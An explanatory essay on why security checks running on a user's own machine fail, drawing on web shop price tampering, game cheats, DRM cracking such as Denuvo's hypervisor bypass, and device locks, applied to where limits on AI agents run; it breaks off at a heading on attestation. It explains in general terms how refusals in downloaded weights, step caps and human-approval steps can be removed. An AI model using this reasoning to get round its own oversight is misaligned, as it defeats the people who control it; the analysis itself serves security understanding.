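# Why client-side enforcement fails in security engineering, and what it implies for AI safeguards

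## Why a check on someone else's machine does not bind them

Client-side enforcement means applying a rule through software that runs on the machine of the person the rule restrains. A website does this when it checks an order form in the customer's browser, and so does a music player that refuses to copy a file. Security engineers have treated this as a design error for decades, because whoever controls a computer can read and change what runs on it, including the code that enforces the rule.

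The same difficulty now affects AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Many of the limits that developers put on these systems run on the user's own computer or sit inside model files that anyone can download. An older argument about browsers, games and shared mainframes bears heavily on how much protection such limits provide. In that argument, the client is the machine or program on the user's side of a connection, where the user can inspect and change it. The server is the machine on the other side, controlled by the party that sets the rules.

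### A shop that keeps its prices in the browser

A web shop sells a kettle for $80. When a customer opens the kettle's page, the server sends her browser an order form with a hidden field that holds the price. The browser does not display this field but sends it back with the rest of the form. When she enters a quantity and clicks the order button, a script in the page checks that the quantity is a positive whole number and that the price is still 80 before letting the browser send the order. The server multiplies the price and quantity it receives and charges the result to her card.

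*CWE-602*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers this mistake, in which a server relies on the client for a mechanism that should protect the server. Honest customers will never notice the mistake, but a customer who wants the kettle for $1 can get it in three ways without breaking into anything.

She can change the value after the script has checked it. The script accepts 80 and the browser prepares the message, but a small program on her own computer, between the browser and the network, holds the message while she replaces 80 with 1. Hiding the field doesn't prevent this. MITRE's *CWE-472*, a related entry, points out that an attacker can alter hidden fields on their way to the server as easily as the fields a user types in.

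She can also remove the check. She saves the page to her disk, deletes the script from her copy, sets the hidden field to 1, opens the copy in her browser and clicks the button.

She can also skip the page and use a few lines of code to send a message directly to the server. The server receives only the message, and nothing in it proves which program composed it. MITRE's *CAPEC-22*, from a companion catalogue of attack patterns, describes an attacker who posts values straight to the server without running the page's scripts.

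Real shops made this mistake. *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* (2000), an alert from the company Internet Security Systems (ISS), named eleven shopping-cart programs that accepted a price from the customer's browser. Some shops also kept discounts in hidden fields, or put the price in the web address, where a customer could change it by retyping a number. Several of the programs tried to confirm that an order came from the shop's own site by checking the referrer, a line in which the browser names the page that the order came from. But the referrer also comes from the client, so a customer can forge it, and the programs that ISS tested accepted orders without one. By the time of the alert, eight of the eleven vendors had changed their products and three had offered no fix.

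Twenty-five years later, the mistake is still common. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public database of software flaws, lists 285 vulnerabilities under CWE-602, some as recent as January 2026. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records a case from December 2025 in which a control panel for Linux servers had a login puzzle to keep out programs that guess passwords, but the login request contained a value that switched the puzzle off.

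The kettle shop can fix this by having the server set the price instead of the browser. The browser now sends an item number and a quantity. The server looks up the item's price in the shop's own database, finds 80, multiplies it by the quantity and charges the customer, ignoring any price in the message. The customer can still edit her page and forge her messages, but changing the item number only orders a different item at that item's price. She can also forge the quantity, and an order for minus one kettle might produce a refund, so the server has to repeat the script's test for a whole number above zero. MITRE's general rule is that the server must repeat every security check the client performs.

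The shop can also leave the price in the page and detect any change to it. ISS recommended a technique from an article by Lincoln Stein, in which the shop computes a checksum over the form's contents and a secret key, then recomputes it when the form comes back. A customer who changes the price to $1 cannot produce a matching checksum without the key. A value can therefore pass safely through the customer's machine if the shop checks it on a different machine when it returns.

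Moving the check to the server does not help if the server checks the wrong thing. In *How to Shop for Free Online*, Wang, Chen and colleagues studied shops that leave payment to an outside cashier such as PayPal. Their attacker could only call the web interfaces of the shop and the cashier, but in any order and with any values. In NopCommerce, a popular open-source shop program, the server recorded each order with its price, then sent PayPal the amount due through the shopper's browser, where the shopper could lower it before paying. PayPal correctly confirmed that a payment had arrived for the order. The shop's server found the order still pending and marked it as paid without comparing the two amounts. Using flaws like this one, and with a lawyer advising them, the researchers checked out goods from real stores and had them delivered, including a DVD, a charger and an alcohol tester. The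 vendors have since fixed the flaws.

To find such errors, Wang and colleagues labelled every value in a transaction with its owner. Under one of their rules, any unsigned value that the shopper's machine sends counts as the shopper's, even if the shop originally wrote it. Engineers call the line where this relabelling happens a trust boundary. Past it, a system must assume that someone else may have changed the data and the code. The kettle shop's trust boundary runs along the server's network connection. A separate concept, the enforcement point, is the place where a system actually allows or stops an action. The shop's designers thought they had put theirs in the browser, but the action that mattered was charging the card, which the server did without checking the price.

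### Tamper-proof, always invoked, small

The theory that explains the kettle shop example is older than the web. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but it worried that an authorized user could write a program to reach files he was not allowed to read. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, proposed a reference monitor to prevent this. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do, then allows or blocks it.

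Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the comparing. It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that its subjects can alter gives no security. It must always be invoked, since any program allowed to bypass it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. He applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but it suspended this confinement whenever the operating system did some work on the program's behalf. If the operating system is treated as the real mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

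The script in the kettle page fails two of the same requirements. It is not tamper-proof, because the customer can delete it, and it is not always invoked, because she can send her order without opening the page. Changing the price after the check is a subtler case of the second failure. The script runs unmodified and on time, but the charge to the card is based on a number that the script never checked. The script does meet the requirement that GCOS III failed, since it is perhaps ten lines long and anyone can verify it. This does not help the shop, because its engineers can verify only the copy they send out, and the customer does not have to run that copy.

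Better programming would not make a client-side check binding. Anderson's reference monitor controls people who use a machine that somebody else guards. He explicitly assumed that the operator identifies every user, physically protects the computer, its storage and its terminals, and secures the lines between them, and he left those tasks to other techniques. On a customer's laptop, the person the check is supposed to control is also the person guarding the machine.

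Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the second of these requirements into a design principle that engineers still cite, complete mediation, which requires the system to check the authority for every access to every object. It follows, they wrote, that a system needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any plan to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. MITRE describes a server that violates both conditions. It accepts two commands, one that logs a user in and one that changes a user's address. The client program sends the second only if the login succeeds, so the server accepts the name in that command without checking that it belongs to whoever logged in. An attacker can delete the login step from his client and send the address change by itself, under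 any name he likes. Industrial control products, which run in power and water systems, can have the same weakness. The same entry cites a 2022 study of such products from ten vendors, several of which left authentication to the client.

Client-side checks still work well against accidents, because the user wants them to work. If a customer types a letter where a number should go, a script in the page can tell her at once, without contacting the server. MITRE adds that such checks save the server a little work and help to detect intruders, because if the server receives an order that the page's own script would have rejected, somebody has probably tampered with the client. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished preventing mistakes from providing security. They wrote that many computer systems then on sale had features that prevented mistakes well enough that anyone who got past them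 had probably meant to, but that it would still be wrong to claim that such systems provided any security.

### Never trust the client

Few web customers ever try to edit a price. Online games test client-side checks more harshly, because a great many players want an advantage over the others and some enjoy taking software apart. In these games, a server keeps the shared world, and each player runs a client that draws the world on the screen and sends the player's commands. Raph Koster, who helped design the early online world Ultima Online, collected the trade's lessons in *The Laws of Online World Design*. One of these laws is "Never trust the client", which he explains by saying that "the client is in the hands of the enemy". People often credit him with the second phrase, but in *How to hack an MMO* (massively multiplayer online game) he writes that the wording may have originated with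 Kelton Flinn, another pioneer of online games, and that many designers probably arrived at it independently.

In Ultima Online, the server sent the client a message with the light level, and the client darkened the picture at night and in dungeons. Koster recounts in *CGDC Presentation*, a talk for other game developers, that players intercepted and blocked this message so they could see clearly in dungeons that were dark for everyone else. One capable player can also equip the rest, since, as Koster warned, people will release programs with buttons and menus to get around anything a game enforces on the client.

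Koster explains that encrypting the traffic between server and client is a weak defense because the client has to decrypt each message before it can act on it. The developer has therefore given every player a working decryption program, and a cheat can read the message from the computer's memory once the client has decrypted it.

The remedy is the server-authoritative game, in which the server's copy of the world overrides the client's. When a player walks towards a wall, the client uses its own copy of the map to move his figure on the screen immediately, since waiting for the server would make the game feel sluggish. It also sends the server a request to move, which the server checks against its own map and its record of the figure's position. If the way is clear, the server updates the record. If there is a wall, it sends back the old position and the figure snaps back on the player's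 screen, which players call rubberbanding.

If the player removes the collision check from his client and makes it ignore the server's corrections, he changes only what he sees. On his screen he passes through the wall and wanders through whatever scenery his computer has already loaded. In the server's record he has not moved, so new objects no longer appear for him in the right places.

This works only if the server checks properly, which takes computing power. Servers often sample players' movements instead of following every step, and apply a rough test, such as whether anyone could have covered that distance in that time. Koster describes how a cheater exploits the gap between this test and the actual rule. The player bumps into the wall, ignores the correction, and sends his next position from just beyond it. The distance is short, so the move passes the test, and he may now be through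 the wall on the server as well. If developers leave a rule on the client, such as the waiting time between two uses of a weapon, players who control what their machine sends can ignore it.

### What the server still cannot settle

Even a thorough server leaves the developer with two problems, and neither of them is a matter of sloppy work.

A game client needs data to draw the scene, and sometimes that data includes more than the player should see. In its early days, EverQuest sent each client the position of every creature in the surrounding zone. The ordinary client displayed only the creatures in view, but a hacked one could plot them all on a small map. The problem is worse in shooting games. An opponent may come around a corner in a fraction of a second, so a server that waited until he was visible to send his position would send it too late. The client therefore receives the positions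 of players behind walls, and a cheating program can draw their outlines on the screen.

Developers can narrow this leak. In the discussion under Koster's essay, one reader recalled that the shooter Quake came with precomputed tables of which parts of a map are visible from which others, and that a server could use them to withhold whatever happens several rooms away. Koster agreed, but noted that the players worth spying on are the ones close enough to appear soon. Calculating every player's exact line of sight on the server would solve this in principle, but he thought it far too slow in practice, and said that most large online worlds just send everything within a certain radius. Another reader proposed sending the data early in encrypted form and sending the key only when the player is entitled to look. This keeps the data unreadable until then, but it adds a delay that may be too long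 for a fast game. Encrypted messages can also reveal information through their size and timing. If a message of a certain size always arrives two seconds before a dragon appears, players will soon learn to hide when they receive one.

Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for trying to control what people do with information after they receive it. They found that computer systems that tried this were rare and incomplete. Copy protection tries to do the same with films and software.

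The other problem is cheating that uses only legal moves. An auto-aim program reads the opponents' positions from the client's memory and fires a perfectly aimed shot the instant one of them appears. The server can confirm that the player is alive, has a bullet and has a clear line of fire. But the player has broken the rule that a person should do the aiming, and the server can't detect this from a message with the shot's coordinates, which are the same whether a person or a program aimed. The same problem arises with programs that play for their owners all evening, gathering herbs or gold. One of Koster's laws is that someone will automate the playing of the game, whatever the designer does.

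Game companies responded with software that watches the player's computer. Koster's essay gives the example of Warden, which Blizzard shipped with World of Warcraft. Warden searched the titles of open windows and the code of running programs for known cheats. But it ran on the player's machine too, so a cheat could in principle alter Warden or what it examined. Koster expected an arms race, and players had already written programs that watched Warden at work. He still saw some point in Warden, because players seemed willing to put up with the spying if it meant that only the most skilled hackers cheated, "instead of damn near everyone".

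He preferred to design games in which the problem hardly arises. The client would be open and would only display the game, while the server made every decision. The game would not depend on quick reactions or on spotting a small plant in a crowded meadow, because a program will always do those things better than a player. He admitted that this was probably unrealistic, because players like fast movement and rich graphics, and both require the client to store and process a good deal of data.

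### Where a limit on an AI agent runs

An AI agent adds another actor to this arrangement. A model consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. A language model by itself only produces text, so to make it an agent, a developer writes a harness. This is software that sends the model a task, reads the action the model proposes (such as opening a file or visiting a web page), executes it, returns the result, and repeats until the task is done. Many developers never hold the weights of the model they use. Instead, a company called the provider runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an API, the interface through which a developer's program sends requests to the model and receives its replies.

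An agency limit is a safeguard meant to restrict how far an AI agent acts on its own. Suppose an agent is not to buy anything. The company that trains the model can teach it to decline purchases, which puts the limit in the weights. The developer can write the harness so that it has no means of paying, halts after a set number of steps, or asks a person to approve each action. Or the provider can run a filter on its servers that inspects traffic to and from the model and blocks anything that looks like an order. These limits would look the same in a demonstration, because in each case a user would ask the agent to buy a kettle and it would not buy one.

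These checks differ in effect when someone wants to remove the limit. As the web shop example shows, the questions to ask about each check are who controls the machine it runs on and whether that is the party the limit should restrain.

Whether a check binds someone depends on who controls the machine it runs on and whom it is meant to restrain. A developer who caps her own agent's spending on her own laptop could remove the cap, but it still protects her from mistakes because she has no wish to get round it, much as a script in a web form catches typing errors. The same code would not stop her from deliberately misusing the agent, just as a script in a shopper's browser cannot stop the shopper from altering a price. Control of the machine can also change while the safeguard stays the same. A model's trained refusals run on the provider's machine as long as the weights stay there, but on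 a stranger's machine once the stranger has downloaded them. Sometimes the party to restrain is the agent itself, which may have been given free access to the computer its harness runs on.

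## Copy protection and device locks

The kettle shop could fix its mistake because it charged the customer's card on its own server. A film studio that sells discs controls no such step, because the buyer must have the film, the key that unscrambles it and a player that can apply the key in her own home. Encryption usually lets two people keep a message from a third, but here the person who receives the message is also the one the studio wants to stop from copying it. Disc encryption therefore has the same weakness that Koster described in encrypted game traffic, since a program that imitates the buyer's player can also decrypt the film.

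A streaming server can refuse to send a film to people who haven't paid, but the picture still has to reach the screens of those who have, and any of them can try to record it.

### How the DVD lost its keys

The film studios and electronics companies behind the DVD protected it with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which dates from 1996. The disc's producer scrambled the film with a title key, encrypted the title key with a disc key, and stored the encrypted title key on the disc. The disc also held about 400 encrypted copies of the disc key, each of which a different player key could decrypt. Companies licensed to build players received their own player keys and promised to keep them secret.

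When a viewer put in a disc, the player used its own key to decrypt the matching entry in this list, which gave it the disc key. It used the disc key to decrypt the title key, then used the title key to unscramble the film as it played. A viewer who copied the scrambled files to a blank disc could not watch the copy, because home recorders could not write the part of the disc that held the list.

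Several companies also sold programs that played DVDs on a PC, and each program had to contain a player key. In 1999 a few programmers reverse-engineered one from Xing Technology, which had hidden its key badly. That October Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian working with two anonymous partners, released DeCSS, which followed the same steps as a licensed player but saved the unscrambled film to the hard disk.

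The designers had planned for such a leak. They could leave the entry for Xing's key off future discs, which would lock out both Xing's program and DeCSS. But CSS keys were only 40 bits long, and the cipher was weaker than even that length suggests. Within weeks, the programmer Frank Stevenson published an attack that let an ordinary PC work out a disc key in seconds without any player key, so withdrawing player keys was no longer useful.

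### Revoking a leaked key

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected the DVD's high-definition successors, HD DVD and Blu-ray, from 2006, used a strong modern cipher with 128-bit keys. Attackers defeated it without breaking the cipher, by finding the keys in a player. A stronger cipher alone would therefore probably not have prevented the DVD's failure.

AACS gave every player a set of device keys and every disc a media key block, a table of encrypted values. The player combined its device keys with the table to compute a media key, which it used in further steps to obtain the title keys and decrypt the film. If one player's keys leaked, the licensing body could revoke them by changing the table on future discs so that they no longer produced the correct media key, while all other players kept working.

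In December 2006 a programmer published software that could decrypt an HD DVD, given the right keys. Members of an online forum soon found such keys in the memory of a PC running a licensed player program. By February 2007 one of them had extracted a single number that could decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. The licensing body revoked the keys in April. Discs with a new key table reached the shops in late May, and within days somebody had posted the number that decrypted those too.

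Revocation worked as designed, but it could not protect discs that people already owned, because the table pressed into a disc cannot be rewritten. Anyone with the old key can still decrypt those discs today. Revocation also burdened paying customers, who had to update their player software before it would play new films. Revoking the key in a living-room player is harder still, since many owners would not know how to update the machine and would think it had broken.

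### Break once, break everywhere

Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers had given a general explanation for such failures in 2002, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" for all the ways people pass copies to one another, from file-sharing programs to home-made discs and passwords sent by email. They made three assumptions: some fraction of users will get any widely distributed object in a form they can copy, users will copy an object if they can and if it interests them, and fast connections link users to one another.

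A copy-protection system has to withstand the most skilled and persistent person who has a copy, because everyone else can use the unprotected version that person produces. Suppose that one buyer in 100,000 can strip the protection from a film, and that a million people buy it. If the buyers act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 1 in 22,000. Even if stronger protection meant that only one buyer in a million could strip it, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that somebody would.

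Biddle and colleagues also considered whether a method that defeats one copy of a player works on every other copy. They called this weakness "break once, break everywhere". CSS was their standard example, since DeCSS worked for anybody who ran it. A system resists this kind of attack if what an attacker learns from one copy is useless on the next, for instance because each copy hides its secrets differently. This resistance protects the players better than it protects the film, because an attacker who breaks a single player still gets the film, which is the same for everyone.

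The same reasoning counted against a plan then before the US Congress to make every computer check music and video for a hidden mark and refuse to play unlicensed copies. The owner could replace a software detector with a different program. If the detector was built into a chip, attackers would learn its secrets within days, while customers expected the hardware to last for years.

The engineers concluded that how well copy protection works depends on how fast copies travel. Even a weak system works among small groups of friends who share only with each other, because a break in one group doesn't reach the others. If copies reached every interested person instantly, even the most sophisticated system would fail. Real networks fall between these extremes, and there protection delays the spread of copies. The engineers excluded military and personal secrets, which few people ever hold. They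 also warned sellers that protection puts them at a disadvantage in the market, because a restricted song is less useful to a paying customer than a free, unrestricted copy.

When a safeguard has to hold on every copy, the first break therefore matters more than how hard the average copy is to break. The consequences depend on whether other people can use what that break produces, and how soon it reaches them.

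### Denuvo, a protection measured in weeks

Publishers had a better chance of protecting games than studios had of protecting films. A player has to display a film as a picture, whereas a game is a program and can keep checking its environment while it runs. Biddle and colleagues thought that tying a program to one computer was easier than protecting a film, though they noted that every such scheme so far had failed. To succeed, a scheme would need a machine identifier that nobody can fake, and the code that checks it would have to be hard to alter.

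Irdeto's Denuvo Anti-Tamper has been the best-known attempt to meet both conditions. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, it takes a fingerprint of the computer's hardware and allows only a limited number of activations. The game activates online when the player first launches it, and the activation lasts until the hardware or software changes. If the player gives the files to a friend, the activation does not carry over because the friend's computer has a different fingerprint. To stop crackers from simply deleting the check, Denuvo runs parts of the game inside a virtual machine, a processor simulated in software whose instructions they must first decipher.

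The same history makes it possible to follow how long this held.

| Period | Time before pirates had a playable copy |
| --- | --- |
| Launch in 2014 | About a month |
| After an early upgrade | About a year and a half without a break |
| 2017 | Often none, with copies out on release day |
| From 2018 | Weeks or months for each game, until a full crack in 2019 |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked, and the rest fell long after release |
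| Early 2026 | Hours |

Denuvo did well in the years after 2020 largely because crackers had to repeat much of the work for each game. Apparently only two people were doing it, first someone using the name Empress and then someone called voices38. In the darknet paper's terms, breaking one game still did not break them all. Publishers were content with that because a big game earns much of its money in the first weeks.

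In December 2025 a collective called MKDev published a demonstration that removed this advantage. It used a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and controls how the hardware appears to it. When Denuvo queries the processor, MKDev's hypervisor, running under Windows, intercepts the query and returns the values needed to pass its check. The game's own files remain largely unchanged. A traditional crack attacks the second of the two conditions from 2002 by altering the code that performs the check, while the hypervisor attacks the first by giving that code false information about the machine.

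It also made the work much quicker to repeat. TechSpot reported that the group releasing the bypasses was soon putting out tens of them a day. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* reports that by April 2026, the pirates' own list of games that nobody had cracked or bypassed was empty except for virtual-reality games. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* adds that a bypass for Capcom's Pragmata appeared two days before its official release.

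Users of these bypasses also took on a security risk. A hypervisor has complete control of the operating system running on it, and to install this one, users first had to turn off several protections that keep malicious software out of the deepest parts of Windows. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* (2026) quotes an administrator of the forum where the releases appeared, who warned that even if the developers were honest, one serious flaw in their code could give an intruder undetectable access. FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games, at first refused to carry the bypasses, but relented when later versions required fewer changes to users' systems, and labelled each one prominently. By April the remaining changes were fairly modest, though users still had to weaken some protections and trust strangers' code with control of their computers. At the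 end of March, TorrentFreak knew of no major incident caused by the bypasses.

Irdeto promised updated protection but said it would not move Denuvo beneath Windows to counter the hypervisor there, which left it with indirect methods. HotHardware mentions checking for signs of an unfamiliar hypervisor and timing the processor's responses, which might take slightly longer when something intercepts them. Some early improvements may have helped a little, since TechSpot reported that one collection of Mega Man games had stayed uncracked for days instead of hours.

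In April 2026, Denuvo and the publisher 2K also reportedly responded by adding a recurring online check to several games, including the single-player Marvel's Midnight Suns. According to Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*, the game now holds an authorization token that expires after 14 days. After that, it will not load until the player goes online to get a new one. The hypervisor can fake a processor's responses because they are predictable, but it can't produce a valid reply from Denuvo's server.

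The server now controls whether the token is renewed, but the code that stops the game without one still runs on the player's computer. A cracker who alters the game can remove that code, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. The new check therefore forces pirates back from the quick, general method to the slow one of cracking each game separately, which has some value for publishers. But it again burdens paying customers, who may be locked out on a long trip or whenever Denuvo's servers fail.

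Full cracking, the slow method, has meanwhile become faster. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that voices38 sped up over the summer of 2026 and released five full cracks on one day in September. Full cracks need no changes to Windows security, so users who were wary of the hypervisor could get the same games without it.

### Locks on what a device may do

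Manufacturers also lock functions of devices they have already sold, such as graphics cards. These locks are the closest precedent for agency limits on AI, because the owner holds a device that could perform the forbidden action and only code prevents it. Device locks favour the manufacturer more than copy protection does, because one unprotected copy of a film can serve everyone, while owners can share only the method for removing a lock and must each apply it to their own device.

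In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who ran long calculations in return for coins, were buying up graphics cards that NVIDIA had designed for games. NVIDIA responded by adding a limiter to the GeForce RTX 3060, released that February. The card's driver, the program the operating system uses to control it, cut mining speed by about half when it detected features of Ethereum's algorithm. Games still ran at full speed. NVIDIA said that nobody could remove the limiter by loading an altered driver, because the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software verified one another.

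Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, NVIDIA itself published a test driver containing internal development code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. The cards accepted the driver because it was a genuine NVIDIA release. NVIDIA withdrew it, but people had already saved copies and were sharing them.

In May 2021 NVIDIA began selling revised cards with a stronger limiter. Developers of mining programs then targeted the limiter's detection, testing how hard a card could work before the limiter reacted. By August one program had reached about 70 per cent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on nearly every model. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later.

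The stronger limiter thus held miners back for about a year, and only partly for much of that time. It is hard to say whether gamers got more cards as a result, since cards stayed scarce throughout 2021. Better signatures would not have made the detection reliable, because it recognised mining by the outward features of programs that miners wrote and could change.

The public had more at stake with drones. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, began building no-fly zones into its products in 2013. The drone used satellite signals to find its position and compared it with a stored map. It would not take off near a large airport, and in flight it would stop at the edge of the zone. Pilots with a good reason to fly there could apply to DJI for an unlock. By 2017 hobbyists were altering their drones' software to get around the no-fly zones, and at least one firm sold such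 modifications. DJI issued updates to close the gaps, but some owners declined to install them.

In January 2025, DJI itself removed the lock in the United States, after similar changes in Europe. Its app now shows a warning in the former no-fly zones, but the pilot can dismiss it and keep flying. DJI argued that the pilot is responsible, that the US aviation authority had never required manufacturers to block flights, and that the police now had a better tool in Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, objected that the automatic zones had contributed a great deal to aviation safety.

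His objection is strong for careless pilots. Someone who flies a newly bought drone near an airport has probably not modified it, and a refusal to take off will stop him where a warning might not. The lock did much less against determined pilots, and Remote ID does not fill that gap, because its signal also comes from the drone. An owner who can remove a no-fly zone may also be able to turn off the broadcast. DJI's decision also showed that a manufacturer that adds a limit voluntarily can withdraw it with an update for every user, including those who would never have tried to remove it.

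### What the law adds

Determined customers can defeat technical locks on their own machines, so legislators have tried to restrain them by law. Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately forbids making or distributing tools whose main purpose is to bypass such measures. The prohibition on tools follows the logic of the darknet paper. Most users depend on a few experts to break the locks, so if a law stopped those experts from sharing their tools, the locks would still work against everyone else.

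The law has had a real effect on companies that can be found and have assets to lose. In 2004 a US court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular DVD-copying programs, and the firm closed within months. No large American software company sells such a program today.

Legal action has done far less against code that people give away. In August 2000 a court in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing DeCSS or linking to it, but by 2002, as Biddle and colleagues noted, the program had spread around the world on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003. In 2007 the AACS licensing body demanded that websites remove its leaked number, which was only 32 characters long and easy to copy. Thousands of people reposted it in protest, and the news site Digg gave up trying to delete it.

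Section 1201 also fits device locks poorly, because it protects copyrighted works, and a restriction such as a no-fly zone is not a copyrighted work. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to let Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers, use the section against a rival's universal remote control, because owners who opened their own garages with the remote infringed no copyright. Manufacturers can argue that the software inside a device is a copyrighted work, and courts have not treated all such arguments alike. The Librarian of Congress also grants exemptions every three years, for example to people who unlock their phones or repair their tractors, but these cover bypassing a lock and not distributing tools for it.

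In September 2026, Denuvo sued voices38, an anonymous cracker, in a federal court in California over 26 games. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of them, but, as Van der Sar explains, section 1201 lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue, and Denuvo says the cracks damage its business. It wants damages and an order that would also cover future games. Even if voices38 never appears in court, such an order would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed.

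The lawsuit seems to have frightened some people. Later that month, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the group known for the hypervisor bypasses had shut down after a member cited the risk of legal action. The shutdown does not remove the group's existing releases or MKDev's published explanation of the method.

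Finding voices38 has proved harder. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that in the autumn Denuvo, with the court's permission, demanded account records from three companies. The chat service Discord had only a deleted username, and Reddit filed eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, produced records for seven accounts. Their billing and login data pointed to Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States, among other places, but none of this gave Denuvo a confirmed name or address. Voices38 then released a crack for Phantom Blade Zero, announcing it from a new Reddit account that spelled "voices38" with a zero. A few days later, in November, Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days.

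## Whether obfuscation or trusted hardware can secure the client

Engineers have seriously tried two ways to stop people from reading and changing the programs on machines they hold. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its user can run it but can't understand how it works. Trusted hardware runs the program inside a chip whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to access. A company that wanted to distribute a powerful AI model and still enforce a limit on it would need at least one of these to work.

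### The virtual black box

Programmers have long had techniques for making code hard to read, and Denuvo's virtual machine is an elaborate example. These techniques slow crackers down, but nobody can say in advance by how much. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), whose main result dates from 2001, examines whether an obfuscator could be proven secure.

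In the best case, an obfuscated client would reveal as little as a server does. When a program runs on a company's server, a customer can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its code. Computer scientists call this black-box access. An obfuscator meets the "virtual black box" standard if the scrambled code on the customer's own disk reveals nothing she could not have learned through black-box access.

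In the formal definition, an obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is not much longer or slower. An attacker A reads O(P) and answers yes (1) or no (0) to some question about P. A simulator S has to answer about as well with only black-box access to P. For every efficient attacker there must be an efficient simulator such that the difference

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S with access to P = 1]|

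is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the program grows. Attackers usually want more than one yes-or-no answer, but an impossibility proof is strongest when it rules out even this modest standard.

The proof uses two small programs, a vault and a tester, built from two random k-bit strings, α and β. The vault returns β if its input is α, and k zeros for any other input. The tester takes another program's code as input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. It stops after a set number of steps, in case the other program never finishes.

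Someone with only black-box access can't tell the vault from a dummy that always returns zeros. To get anything but zeros out of the vault, she has to guess α, and if k is 128, each guess has one chance in 2^128 of being right. To get a 1 out of the tester, she would have to give it a program that turns α into β, and she has no such program.

Someone who has the obfuscated code of the tester and of either the vault or the dummy can find out which of the two she has by giving its code to the tester as input. She doesn't have to understand any of the code. Because the obfuscator must preserve what the programs do, the tester runs the obfuscated vault on α, gets β and returns 1. Given the dummy, it returns 0, except in the one case in 2^k where β is all zeros. Stronger obfuscation can't prevent this, because obfuscated code is still a short description of everything a program does, which another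 program can take as input, and black-box access doesn't provide such a description.

Barak and colleagues turned this into a result about a single program by joining the two, with an extra input bit that selects the vault or the tester. The attacker splits the program and feeds the vault half to the tester half. Circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed size, need a more complicated construction, because the obfuscated vault may be too big for the tester's input. Like most of cryptography, that version assumes one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It yields programs whose entire source code anyone can reconstruct from any equivalent program, although black-box access doesn't reveal even one particular bit of it. The result also covers obfuscators that introduce occasional errors. Under a further assumption, such as the hardness of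 factoring, it covers shallow circuits of threshold gates, which are close relatives of simple neural networks.

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to hide. The paper describes its own counterexample as somewhat contrived. A program that only checks a password, for instance, can store a scrambled form of the password and compare the scrambled input with it. But a company can't rely on a general-purpose obfuscator to protect whatever it ships. It needs a separate argument that its own program can be hidden, and nobody has one for a language model trained to refuse some requests.

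### A weaker guarantee that is possible

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker standards that their proof did not rule out. The most fruitful has been indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that when two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Researchers proposed candidate obfuscators for years, and others broke several of them. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build one from four assumptions that cryptographers already considered well founded.

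The guarantee is only that a reader can't tell which version of a program was obfuscated, so it doesn't ensure that any particular secret stays hidden. If some version of the same size hides the secret, the obfuscated program hides it too, since otherwise a reader could tell the versions apart. But if every version reveals the secret, the obfuscated program will as well. A company would therefore have to show that some version of its model hides what it wants to keep secret.

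In any case, the method currently requires too much computation to be practical. The known constructions require an enormous amount of cryptographic computation for each small step of a program, and a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word it produces.

Even a fast and perfect obfuscator would not fully secure an AI agent, because it protects the inside of the program while the user still controls everything around it. If an obfuscated agent stops after 50 steps, its user can start a new copy and paste in the work so far. If the agent waits for a person to approve each purchase, the user can write a short script that types "yes".

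### How attestation works

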